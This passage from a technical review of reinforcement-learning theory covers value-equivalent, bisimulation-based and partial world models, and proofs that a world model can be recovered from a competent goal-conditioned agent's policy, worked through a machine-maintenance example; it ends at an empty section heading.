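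Grimm and colleagues show that with n states, n linearly independent functions rule out every model except the true one, provided that the policies cover every action. Since probabilities add to 1, every model averages a constant function correctly, so n − 1 further functions are enough. If the agent can't represent the true model, there may be no model left. For a model used in this way, the diversity of a set of tasks is the number of linearly independent value functions it supplies.

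### Why the "proper" version permits more models

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) loosens the requirement by asking the model to agree with the environment after k applications of the Bellman operator instead of one. As k grows, the starting function matters less. In the limit it has no effect, and the only requirement is that every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment.

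For example, suppose a press earns 1 on one day and nothing on the next, in a fixed cycle that nobody can alter. The two states have values of 5.26 and 4.74. Now take a model in which the press never changes state and earns 0.526 every day in the first state and 0.474 every day in the second. It gets every transition and daily reward wrong but both values right. It also predicts two-day returns exactly, whatever function we use to value the state reached after those two days, because the errors cancel over each cycle.

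The proper version permits more models because it tests each policy only on that policy's own value function. A model passes for a policy π if its Bellman operator for π leaves v_π, the policy's value function in the environment, unchanged. The operator leaves only one function unchanged, so v_π is also the value function of π in the model. Even when the set contains every policy, several models can pass. Each of them gives every policy its true value, so a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. In a simulated grid of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a model of this kind whose trajectories included diagonal moves that the grid itself doesn't allow.

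The guarantee requires the set of policies to include every deterministic one. If the set omits the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue that policy and the planner may choose another. Grimm and colleagues show, under some simplifying assumptions, that training MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns its own model for chess, Go and Atari games, enforces proper value equivalence for a single policy, the current one. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that the model is less accurate when evaluating unfamiliar policies, which limits how much planning can improve on the current one. MuZero partly makes up for this by steering its search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

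Requiring one transition function to fit several tasks also leaves fewer functions to choose from. Suppose it must give every policy its true value under n known reward functions, each with a reward of 1 in a different state. These values are the discounted time each policy spends in each state, which determines the transition function completely.

### Freezing a variable that no value depends on

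Suppose the state is a pair (X, Y), where X is the machine's condition and Y is the weather, which affects neither the machine nor the rewards. Build a model with the true rewards and the true transitions for X, but in which tomorrow's weather is always y₀:

p̃(x′, y′ | x, y, a) = p(x′ | x, y, a) if y′ = y₀, and 0 otherwise.

If the value v_π depends only on x, averaging it over tomorrow's states gives Σ p(x′ | x, y, a) v_π(x′) in both the model and the environment. This sum doesn't depend on tomorrow's weather, so v_π satisfies the model's Bellman equation and is the policy's value there too. A model in which it always rains, or one in which it never rains, is therefore as good as the true one, and the number of acceptable models grows with the number of possible values of Y. One-step value equivalence for all functions would exclude these models unless the weather really never changed,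 because those functions include the indicator of dry weather.

This argument by Grimm and colleagues also restricts the policies. If an engineer runs the machine only on dry days, the value of that policy depends on the weather, even though the weather doesn't affect the machine, and the frozen model gets that value wrong. The error is harmless in this example because the optimal values depend only on X. They therefore satisfy the frozen model's equations too, so the frozen model and the real environment have the same best actions in every state.

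Freezing the weather can make the model much smaller. With three conditions and two actions, a full transition table has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 entries. If the weather can take 1,000 values, a table covering both condition and weather has 18 million entries, but the frozen model still needs only the original 18 and the value y₀.

### Merging states that behave alike

Freezing Y changes the dynamics but keeps all the states. The alternative is to merge states. A bisimulation groups states so that any two in the same group yield the same rewards under every action and have the same probability of moving to each group. To find the coarsest one for a set of tasks:

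1. Group together the states that have the same rewards for every action in every task.
2. Split any group whose members differ, under some action, in their probability of moving to one of the groups.
3. Repeat the second step until no group splits.

For task A, the first step gives the groups "sound" and "unsound". Worn machines stay unsound even if they crack, and cracked machines stay unsound too, so neither group needs to be split. The resulting model has two states and omits the 0.1 probability that a worn machine cracks. If we add task B, the rewards for ordering a part differ between worn and cracked machines, so the model must distinguish them and include that probability again.

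When the agent can't see the state, we can apply the same definition to histories. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* to learn compact memories from images. Whether we merge states or histories, the agent can treat the groups as states without losing any achievable reward.

But the coarsest bisimulation isn't always the smallest model that supports optimal behaviour. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes bisimulation as one of the strictest forms of state abstraction. For example, suppose running a worn machine earned 0.3, running a cracked one earned 0.1, and stopping either earned 1. An optimal agent would stop both, so it could merge the two states, as the procedure for overlaying best actions would show. A bisimulation has to keep them apart because the rewards for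 running the machines differ.

Rosas and colleagues identify another limit, which applies even to a model that must reproduce every outcome exactly. Suppose a fourth state behaves exactly like a fair coin toss between worn and cracked. Bisimulation keeps this state because it is identical to neither, but a model could drop it and toss the coin instead. To detect such redundancy, they list the probabilities of all possible sequences of outcomes for each state, then count how many of these lists are linearly independent. If the count equals the number of states, no smaller model exists. If it is lower, a smaller model may exist, but they know of no general method for building one with ordinary probabilities. A model that allows negative "probabilities" can always get down to that count, but nobody can then simulate its sequence of states or say what the states mean.

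The difficulty disappears if the model's state contains only information from the past. Rosas and colleagues prove that bisimulation then always leads to the same smallest model, called the ε-transducer. It merges two histories exactly when they give the same predictions for all future outcomes under all future actions. This model is enough for any task defined on those outcomes, and only an agent with fewer tasks can use a smaller one.

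Approximate merging can save more. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proves that the error in an agent's estimate of the optimal values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving its simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the merged states differ. He recommends starting with a coarse model and refining it once the learning error falls below the abstraction error, because further practice with the coarse model then helps little.

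### Knowing the effects of only some actions

A model can also leave out actions. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, define an intent as the result an action is supposed to have, such as a red block ending up in a robot's gripper. An affordance is a state and an action whose actual result is close to the intended one. Picking up the block is an affordance when the gripper is beside it, but not when the gripper is across the room. A partial model predicts only the results of afforded actions.

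They prove that competence implies such a model. Their tasks are sequences of up to n steps, each of which requires a particular action, an immediate outcome or an eventual goal. Regret is the best achievable probability of completing the task minus the agent's own. Suppose a deterministic agent's regret exceeds ζ on a randomly chosen task with probability less than δ, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. Its policy then encodes an estimate of the transition probabilities for all afforded actions, with a typical error of

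φ = ½ √[ (1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ)) ].

The error exceeds φ by ε or more with probability at most ρ^(nε)/(1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)). For n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, φ is 0.055, and the error is below 0.076 with probability at least 95%. Halving φ requires tasks four times as deep.

This competence covers a narrow set of actions, but the agent must still handle long and varied combinations of them. The proof also assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful because a robot that misjudges one grip will probably fail every task that uses that grip.

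Partial models also reduce the amount of search needed for planning. Suppose only one sequence of five actions completes a task. With 20 actions to choose from at each step, a random search needs 20⁵ = 3.2 million attempts on average. If only five actions are afforded and the sequence uses no others, searching just those five takes an average of 5⁵ = 3,125 attempts. But if the partial model lacks one of the required actions, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the omitted actions a small probability and adjust it automatically, which increases the number of attempts by at most a factor of e(2L + 3) for a sequence of length L. That factor is about 35 here, so the restricted search would need at most about 110,000 attempts. If one of the five required actions is missing, the upper bound rises to about 4 million, which is no better than searching all 20 actions.

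One experiment compared partial and full models on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. In both versions, a large language model predicted the result of each action. In the partial version, the language model first listed the possible actions, and the search considered only those.

| Test | Full model | Partial model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks: average search score | 0.0 | 3.75 |
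| 3 blocks: simulations needed | more than 4 (the limit) | 2.75 |
| 3 blocks: steps to complete the task | more than 10 (the limit) | 5 |
| 5 blocks: reward when acting | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| 7 blocks: reward when acting | −0.84 | 0.21 |

With three blocks and a perfect list of possible actions, the robot needed only two steps, so errors in the language model's list hurt its performance. In a separate test, a perfect simulator replaced the language model's predictions, but wrong lists still made the search fail. The results, averaged over only four runs, show that restricting the search helps. They don't test the theorem, because the researchers described the intents to the language model instead of recovering a partial model from a competent agent.

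### Predicting the reward instead of the world

An agent that makes only one kind of decision could go further and predict no outcomes at all. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that write machine-learning programs and must decide which ones to keep in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*. Running a program can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to predict how it would perform. The researchers point out that this prediction is a garbling of the information the agent already has, so by Blackwell's argument it can't lead to better choices than the best rule for choosing directly from that information.

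Training a model to predict everything a program produces can also lead to worse choices. In one of their examples, a program succeeds with probability 0.8 and its rival with probability 0.3. Each run also logs ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries, each of which is "yes" with probability 0.1 for the first program and 0.9 for the second. Suppose the model can use only one probability for everything a program produces. The best fit to all eleven results is then (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11, or about 0.16, for the first program and about 0.85 for the second, so the model always prefers the worse program. The same model would choose correctly if its designers fitted it only to success.

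Lee and colleagues trained a model called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs to predict which would score higher. On 12,438 other pairs, it was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. Three existing agents completed tasks 4.4 to 7.5 times faster on average when they used ForeCritic, and their mean scores rose or stayed within 0.01 of the originals.

This is good evidence that learning from real runs helps, but weaker evidence against predicting outcomes. The general-purpose models hadn't trained on these runs, and the researchers didn't train a model of the same size to predict whole outcomes from the same data. The theorem doesn't rule out that predicting an outcome first helps a limited network approach the best rule. The theorem also assumes that the decision is known in advance. An accurate prediction of the whole run could also show which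 program will use less memory, which ForeCritic can't predict.

### What the omission costs when the tasks change

Like the engineer who has only the sensor, an agent that can't see the machine's state can reduce each reading to 1 bit, equivalent to the fault light, if it is trained on task A alone. If it then gets task B for a machine it has already read, it averages 0.25 instead of 0.35, and no further computation on what it remembers can recover the lost 0.10.

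The agent may be able to take a new reading. If the machine hasn't changed and the sensor's errors are independent, this brings the agent's average back to 0.35. But an agent that had kept the first reading would now have two, and would average 0.37. So discarding the first reading still lowers the average by 0.02, or by the full 0.10 if the sensor is no longer available.

Missing dynamics are different because every machine of this kind shares them. An agent that has forgotten how often worn machines crack can estimate the rate by running some. A hundred days of running worn machines would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.03 and crack about ten machines. The agent must first recover the distinction between worn and cracked, since otherwise it can't notice when a machine cracks. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng,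 Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works similarly. When a new task arrives, the system can add variables to its state, and it chooses actions to reveal what those variables do. Such relearning isn't always possible, for instance if the informative action is too dangerous to repeat.

Narrow models can help an agent with limited capacity, because capacity used on irrelevant detail is unavailable for its tasks. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models fitted to predict every transition, in two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had to be small. Freed and colleagues found a similar advantage in six simulated control tasks with moving backgrounds and other distractions. Their bisimulation-based agent averaged 701 points, against 277 for a version of DreamerV3, a leading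 agent that learns to reconstruct its observations. Part of that gap came from other design differences, but their own agent's score fell to 417 when they made it reconstruct images too. Narrow models also reduce the computation needed for search, as the robot experiments show. In *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, Alver and Precup (2023) argue that narrow models help even agents that never stop learning, because models of only the relevant aspects work better when conditions change and accumulate fewer errors.

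Which information is relevant depends on the tasks, which the agent may not know in advance. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that information their agent discards for one task may be essential for another, so it must relearn its representation whenever the reward changes. Relearning takes time and new data, and it cannot recover old readings. The agent performs badly in the meantime. A planner whose partial model lacks a necessary action may never find a solution, even if the new task is easy. A broad model avoids these problems. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, notes that an agent with the exact posterior and the true dynamics can plan for any reward that depends on the hidden state, so it needs only to be told the new reward.

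Whether an agent should keep information for new tasks depends on how likely those tasks are and how many resources it takes to prepare for them. Keeping the full posterior takes 1.5 bits per machine instead of 1. If task B replaces task A with probability 0.01 and no new reading is possible, the extra half bit raises the expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 per machine. That gain probably justifies storing three short labels in a logbook, but perhaps not years of video. Rosas's strategy of starting coarse and refining later suits dynamics that the agent can observe again, but not readings that it will never see again.

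## Reading the environment's dynamics from a policy with many goals

An agent with a narrow set of tasks can perform them adequately even if its model of the environment's transition function is badly wrong. Richens and colleagues instead consider an agent that achieves so many goals so well that an observer can work out the transition function from its choices alone. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their result covers the remaining case by deriving a model from a policy and its goals.

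### Worlds, goals and failure rates

Their world is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states, at least two actions and a transition function, but no built-in rewards. The agent sees the state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Our machine meets these conditions with two additions. Running a sound machine now sometimes wears it out, and the engineer has a third action, an overhaul, that makes any machine sound again. Running a worn machine for a day still cracks it with probability 0.1, and the observer wants to find this transition probability, P.

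The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these simple goals, called sub-goals, such as "eventually run a worn machine, then find it cracked the next day". The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A composite goal is a set of alternative sequential goals, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

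The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy with a failure rate δ, meaning that on every goal of depth n or less, it succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. So δ bounds the agent's fractional regret on its worst goal, rather than its average across goals.

### Finding where the agent switches

To estimate the probability that running a worn machine cracks it, the observer proceeds as follows:

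1. Fix a number of tries, N, and a number k.
2. Give the agent a composite goal with two alternatives. In the first, it stops the machine today, then runs a worn machine N times and sees it crack at most k times. In the second, it overhauls the machine today, then runs a worn machine N times and sees it crack more than k times.
3. Record the agent's first action, which commits it to one of the alternatives.
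4. Repeat for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let k* be the first k for which the agent chooses "at most k".
5. Estimate P as k*/N.

Between tries the agent has to get back to a worn machine. It always can, and there is no deadline, so these detours don't affect its chance of success. The number of cracks in N tries therefore has a binomial distribution that depends only on P. For 20 tries and P = 0.1, the best achievable chances are:

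| k | At most k cracks | More than k cracks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | more than 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | at most 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | at most 3 |

An optimal agent switches at k = 2, the median number of cracks, so the estimate is 2/20 = 0.10. The observer needs only the agent's first action each time, so the 20 tries never have to take place.

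Each of these choices is a two-action task whose best action changes at one threshold value of P. With 20 tries, the first three thresholds are about 0.034, 0.083 and 0.131, so if the agent switches at k = 2, P is between 0.083 and 0.131. The method is the same as offering an engineer repair contracts at different prices, except that the thresholds here divide the possible values of a transition probability rather than the possible posteriors.

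A less capable agent can switch at a slightly wrong value of k. Suppose δ = 0.5, so the agent needs only half of the best achievable chance of success. It can choose the worse alternative at k = 1, because 0.39 is more than half of 0.61, but not at k = 0 or k = 2. It therefore switches at k = 1 or k = 2, and the estimate is 0.05 or 0.10.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ always satisfies

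|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof bounds the distance between k*, where the agent switches, and the expected number of cracks. Just before the switch the agent chose "more than k* − 1", and at the switch it chose "at most k*". Each time, the chosen option had to be at least 1 − δ times as likely as the alternative. So the probability of at least k* cracks and the probability of at most k* cracks are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 0.49 for δ = 0.04. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a count is t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same bound holds below the mean, so k* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. The mean is NP and the standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), so dividing by N gives an error of at most √(P(1 − P)/(N(1 − δ))). Each try takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one,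 so N tries have depth n = 2N + 1, which gives the formula above.

For goals of depth 50 and a failure rate of 0.04, the limits are:

| True probability P | Limit on the error | Limit as a share of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 205% |

The absolute error is smallest for rare transitions, but the relative error is largest. For P = 0.01, the limit on the error is twice P, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that treats the transition as impossible. Depth 50 allows 24 tries, and the chance of no cracks in 24 tries is above one half for any P below 0.028, so an agent that believed such cracks never happened would still make the right choice for every k. Guaranteeing an error of at most half of P when P = 0.01 would require goals with a depth of about 826. For transitions that really are impossible, the estimate is exactly 0, because any agent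 with δ below 1 must refuse to bet on them.

Raising the failure rate δ from 0.04 to 0.99 makes the limit on the error only about ten times larger, and making the goals about a hundred times deeper offsets the increase. The effect is small because, when k is far from the median, one alternative has almost no chance of success, so even an agent with only a hundredth of the best achievable chance has to avoid it. For agents close to optimal, the error falls faster, roughly as 1/n plus a term proportional to δ/√n.

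### Agents with only immediate goals

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero, so it leaves open whether short-sighted agents need a model. Theorem 2 of the same paper resolves this for goals that concern only the next state, by showing that an agent can be optimal for all of them without its policy implying any limit on any single transition probability.

For an immediate goal, the best action is the one most likely to lead to a desired state. The proof constructs an environment in which all actions have the same transition probabilities. No action is then better than any other, so every policy is optimal for every immediate goal. This is true whatever those probabilities are, so any policy the observer sees is compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

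Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure can even partially determine the transition probabilities from a policy that is optimal only for immediate goals. This is slightly stronger than their proof supports. If an optimal agent runs a worn machine when its goal is to find it cracked tomorrow, an observer learns that running the machine is at least as likely to crack it as stopping or overhauling it. The observer can therefore learn how actions rank and rule out some transition functions. But the ranking would be the same whether running cracked the machine with probability 0.1 or 0.9.

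### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in a given state. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The observer used a simpler version of the procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures instead of counting successes in any order.

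| Steps of experience | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error at every depth. Deeper goals helped most with experienced agents, but even then going beyond depth 50 helped little, because the remaining error came mostly from the agent. The researchers measured competence as the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret was at most 0.04. The average error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth.

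The observer recovered the transition function with a low average error, even though the theorem guarantees nothing when δ = 1. At every depth and every level of training, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals, meaning that they had no chance of success where an optimal agent had some.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether capable agents must have models, because every agent learned an explicit transition model from its experience and planned with it. The observer had no access to that model, so the results show that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's behaviour, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

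### Agents that fail at some goals

We should expect complete failure on some goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent isn't optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is a deep enough goal on which it breaks the limit. This is because small shortfalls multiply across steps. For example, an agent with 99% of the best chance at each of 69 independent steps has less than half of the best chance overall. So although the error limit tends to zero as n grows, we can't take an imperfect agent of this kind and let n grow indefinitely at a fixed δ.

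Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average. His version assumes only that regret is low on average over all transitions and all values of k, and it lets the agent choose at random. The observer adds up the probabilities with which the agent chooses "more than k", subtracts one half and divides by N. An optimal agent with 20 tries and P = 0.1 chooses "more than k" twice, which gives 1.5/20 = 0.075. An agent that chose it with probability 1 at k = 0, 0.7 at k = 1 and 0.2 at k = 2 would give 0.07. The average error of these estimates is at most

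2t × (average of √(P(1 − P)/N)) + (average regret)/c(γ) + a term of order 1/N,

where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), as in his memory theorem, t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ can be any margin between 0 and 1/2.

This average error can be small even without any knowledge of the environment, because it covers every possible next state and most transitions in a large environment are impossible. With 20 states, the probabilities of the next states add to 1, so a table of zeros has an average error of exactly 0.05. Suppose each action has five equally likely outcomes. With 100 tries, an average regret of 0.01 and γ = 0.2, the first two terms of Nayebi's limit add up to about 0.05, no better than the table of zeros. With 10,000 tries and a regret of 0.001, they add up to about 0.005. The assumption is much more realistic than a worst-case limit, but the guarantee becomes useful only for very good agents.

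Cifuentes also allows random choices but keeps the worst-case assumption. His result requires δ below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best achievable chance of success, and the observer learns nothing from its choices. The observer looks for the point where the agent stops favouring "more than k". The error still falls as one over the square root of N, but with larger constants. For 50 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the error bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent.

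Lu and colleagues take another approach and certify one transition at a time. They use goals whose best achievable chance depends only on the transition in question, and ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, which must be below 1/2, the error is at most

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For the same 50 tries, this is about 0.02. An agent can therefore perform very badly in most of the environment and still show accurate knowledge of a few transitions. But the second term doesn't shrink as the number of tries grows, so for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the limit of Richens and colleagues is tighter beyond about 2,100 tries.

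The certificate also requires the true probability, or a good independent estimate, because the observer has to check that it lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. An observer who knows the true value could instead compare it directly with the agent's estimate. So the method is suited to auditing an agent in a simulator, and can't discover dynamics that nobody knows. In a simulated maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

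### Goals with only two alternatives

Written as a composite goal, "at most 2 cracks in 20 tries" lists 211 different orders of events. Together, the two alternatives list all 2²⁰ orders, more than a million. Cifuentes shows that goals with two sequences are enough. One sequence requires r successes in a row and the other s failures in a row, so their best achievable chances are Pʳ and (1 − P)ˢ. These are essentially the goals Richens and colleagues used in their experiment.

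Suppose the agent chooses between getting a crack in one try and getting no crack in s tries in a row. With P = 0.1, the first has probability 0.1. The second has probability 0.109 for s = 21 and 0.098 for s = 22, so an optimal agent chooses the second at s = 21 and the first at s = 22. From this switch, the observer can conclude that P lies between 0.0996 and 0.103. With the counting goals for 20 tries, which have nearly the same depth, the observer could only place P between 0.083 and 0.131.

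This example is favourable, but the improvement is general. Cifuentes proves that the error falls at least as fast as (log n)/n for deterministic agents that are optimal or have a failure rate below 1/2. He therefore gets a more accurate model while assuming less about which goals an agent can achieve.

### When the agent can't see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn if it saw only part of the state. Cifuentes proves that his result for random policies still holds in that case, even if every state looks the same to the agent. He calls this somewhat counterintuitive, since the agent may never know where it is.

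This is because the goals don't require it to know. A blindfolded engineer who runs, stops and overhauls the machine at random will eventually have run a worn machine 20 times, with a 0.1 probability of a crack each time. With no deadline, this works as well as any careful plan, and the engineer could even achieve the goal without ever finding out. Only the first decision matters, between "at most k" and "more than k", and making it well requires knowing P.

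The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every observation were the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities. He also suspects that the result could fail if quick success counted for more than slow success, because moving at random would then no longer be optimal.

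In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav aim to recover a model of the observation dynamics, which predicts what the agent will see next. They work with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), environments whose state the agent can't fully see. They assume that the environment resets after each episode, so an observer can recreate a history and question the agent again from the same point. Under this assumption, any agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals implicitly encodes such a model.

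Recreating a long history exactly takes many attempts. If the machine's sensor gives one of four readings a day, ten days allow more than a million possible sequences. Goyal and Yadav therefore accept any history that leaves the belief state close enough to the target. This adds a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially. They make a stronger optimality assumption than Nayebi, whose threshold bets also concern observations but allow average regret.

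### Are the goals just questions about probabilities?

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that succeeding at this class of goals is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities, and that the class "feels unnatural". Cifuentes says something similar about his own proof. Each of its goals depends on the world only through one probability, and the agent otherwise needs only arithmetic to decide which alternative is more likely. An agent that succeeds at these goals is in effect correctly answering a long series of disguised questions about P, so it is unsurprising that we can work out P from its answers.

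The objection is right that variety alone isn't enough. The machine has three states and three actions, which gives nine state-action pairs for each step and about 3.5 billion goals of the form "eventually take these ten actions, each in a given state, in this order". An agent that acts at random achieves every one of them with probability 1, because it can always reach every state and has no deadline. It is therefore optimal for all of these goals, but its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. The same is true for sequences of a hundred or a thousand steps, so depth alone isn't enough either.

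Depth isn't always necessary either. Nayebi's threshold bets set an event against a lottery, so an observer could measure P through bets on whether a worn machine will crack today, each settled within a day. Theorem 2 doesn't rule this out, because the goals it covers don't include lotteries with known odds. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses repeated tries instead of a lottery. N tries give N thresholds, and deeper goals give more accurate estimates because they place the thresholds closer together.

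The test is therefore whether the best action changes as P changes, and at how many values of P it changes. It is the same test as for a separating set of tasks, applied to transition functions instead of posteriors.

Richens and colleagues partly answer this. Their proof uses only a small subset of the goals, and they expect that many other sets of tasks would also work, though they leave finding them to future research. They add that several existing agents already follow arbitrary instructions in linear temporal logic, the formal language the proof uses for its goals. Ordinary tasks with the same thresholds are also easy to find. Suppose an engineer has to order new casings for the next 20 runs of a worn machine, and an unused casing costs as much as a missing one. The best order is the median number of cracks, which is 2. An engineer who orders well for 20, 50 and 200 runs, at various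 prices, reveals P as precisely as the artificial goals do.

But nobody orders parts for faults that don't matter, so ordinary tasks will have many thresholds for some transitions and none for others. Such tasks require only a partial model, like the one Khetarpal and colleagues derive from a limited set of intended results. The theorem still holds, but the slogan that general agents contain world models needs the qualification that "general" includes being good at goals whose best action depends on each probability in the model.

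### Does the agent have the model that the observer recovers?

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They also make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. A lay summary of the work, *General agents need world models*, goes further and concludes that there is "no capability without understanding".

An observer can recover a model from an agent that can't use it. For example, an agent might consist only of a list. For the chance that a worn machine cracks, the list has 21 entries, which are "more than" for k = 0 and 1, and "at most" for k = 2 to 20. From these entries, an observer can estimate the chance as 0.10. But the list has no entry for whether a worn machine is likely to survive a week of running, so the agent can't answer that question, although the observer could work it out from the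 recovered model. An engineer who looks up each answer in the manufacturer's manual would also pass the observer's test, and in that case the information is in the manual.

The best reply is that the theorem concerns information, which has to come from somewhere. The procedure's only input is the policy, and the same procedure works for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions. Richens and colleagues contrast this with training a second model to find world features in a network's internal activity. That training uses examples of the right answers, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or in the second model. The procedure uses no such examples, so whoever made the list must have known, or found out, roughly how often worn machines crack.

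Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so a limit on program length would exclude a list that covered all of them. But the proof relies on a set of goals small enough to fit in a table, so it doesn't exclude a list. Harwood and colleagues also say that their information-theoretic result doesn't show what form an internal model takes or how it is implemented.

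An observer could also "recover" a model from an agent that knows nothing. Suppose an agent always chooses "at most k". That would be optimal in a world where worn machines never cracked, so an observer who assumed the agent was competent would conclude that P is 0. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a different world in which it performs well on all of them, and that this world differs noticeably from the real one in at least one transition probability. So the observer has to know how well the agent performs in the real environment before drawing conclusions from its choices. Classical results such as Savage's, which represent a rational agent as if it had beliefs and preferences, don't include this check. Richens and colleagues remark that one could assign a world model to a purely random policy in this way without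 learning anything about the world.

They also describe a version that recovers the agent's own beliefs. If we assume that the agent has a model and performs well according to it, the same procedure returns that model, with the same limit on the error. For the agent that always chooses "at most k", the procedure would return the false belief that worn machines never crack. This can be useful for finding out what an agent believes, but it can't prove that the agent must have a model, because it assumes that the agent has one.

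The procedure can also miss a world model that the agent has. An agent might know exactly how often worn machines crack and still make poor choices because it is bad at planning or at calculating binomial probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate what such an agent knows, and that examining its internal activity might reveal the model when questioning it does not.

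## Counting how many goals pin down an environment

Richens and colleagues use composite goals to recover a transition function, but reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximize a reward function. Harwood and colleagues ask how much an observer can learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for just one reward function. The observer knows the reward function and that the policy is optimal, but doesn't know any of the transition probabilities.

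### What one reward function reveals

In this set-up, the agent sees the state and always takes the same action in the same state. With n states and m actions, it has mⁿ possible policies. The reward depends only on the state and must differ between at least two states. The agent can maximize discounted reward, total reward over a fixed number of steps, or long-run average reward. If the observer starts with a uniform prior over all transition functions, learning the optimal policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

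The machine has three states and three actions (run, stop and overhaul), so the policy provides 3 log₂ 3 = 4.75 bits. The transition function has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 free parameters, because each of the nine state-action pairs has three probabilities that add to 1. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides 46.4 bits, and the transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters.

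The proof swaps the effects of actions. Suppose one policy always runs the machine, and another orders an overhaul when the machine is cracked and runs it otherwise. Take any environment in which "always run" is optimal, and swap the effects that running and overhauling have on a cracked machine. In the new environment, the second policy moves the machine between states exactly as "always run" did in the old one, so it earns the same reward. Every other policy in the new environment also earns the same reward as some policy in the old one, so none can beat the second policy, and it is optimal.

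The swap only reorders the list of transition probabilities, so it doesn't change the volume of a set of environments. The two policies are therefore optimal in equal volumes. The same argument works for any pair of policies, so each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in a fraction 1/mⁿ of all environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

This assumes that each environment has only one optimal policy. Ties can occur, for example when two actions have identical effects. But the difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues show that the difference is not zero everywhere by constructing an environment in which one of the two policies is better.

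The prior doesn't have to be uniform, but it must stay the same when two actions' effects are swapped in any one state. This is a strong condition. Most people would expect an overhaul to do much the same for a worn machine as for a cracked one, so they would consider an environment less likely if the swap were made in only one of those states. For such an observer, n log₂ m is only an upper limit. Harwood and colleagues prove that this limit holds for every continuous prior, since there are only mⁿ possible policies. An observer who is already 90% sure which of two actions is best in some state gains an average of 0.47 bits from finding out, rather than 1.

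### A minimum number of goals

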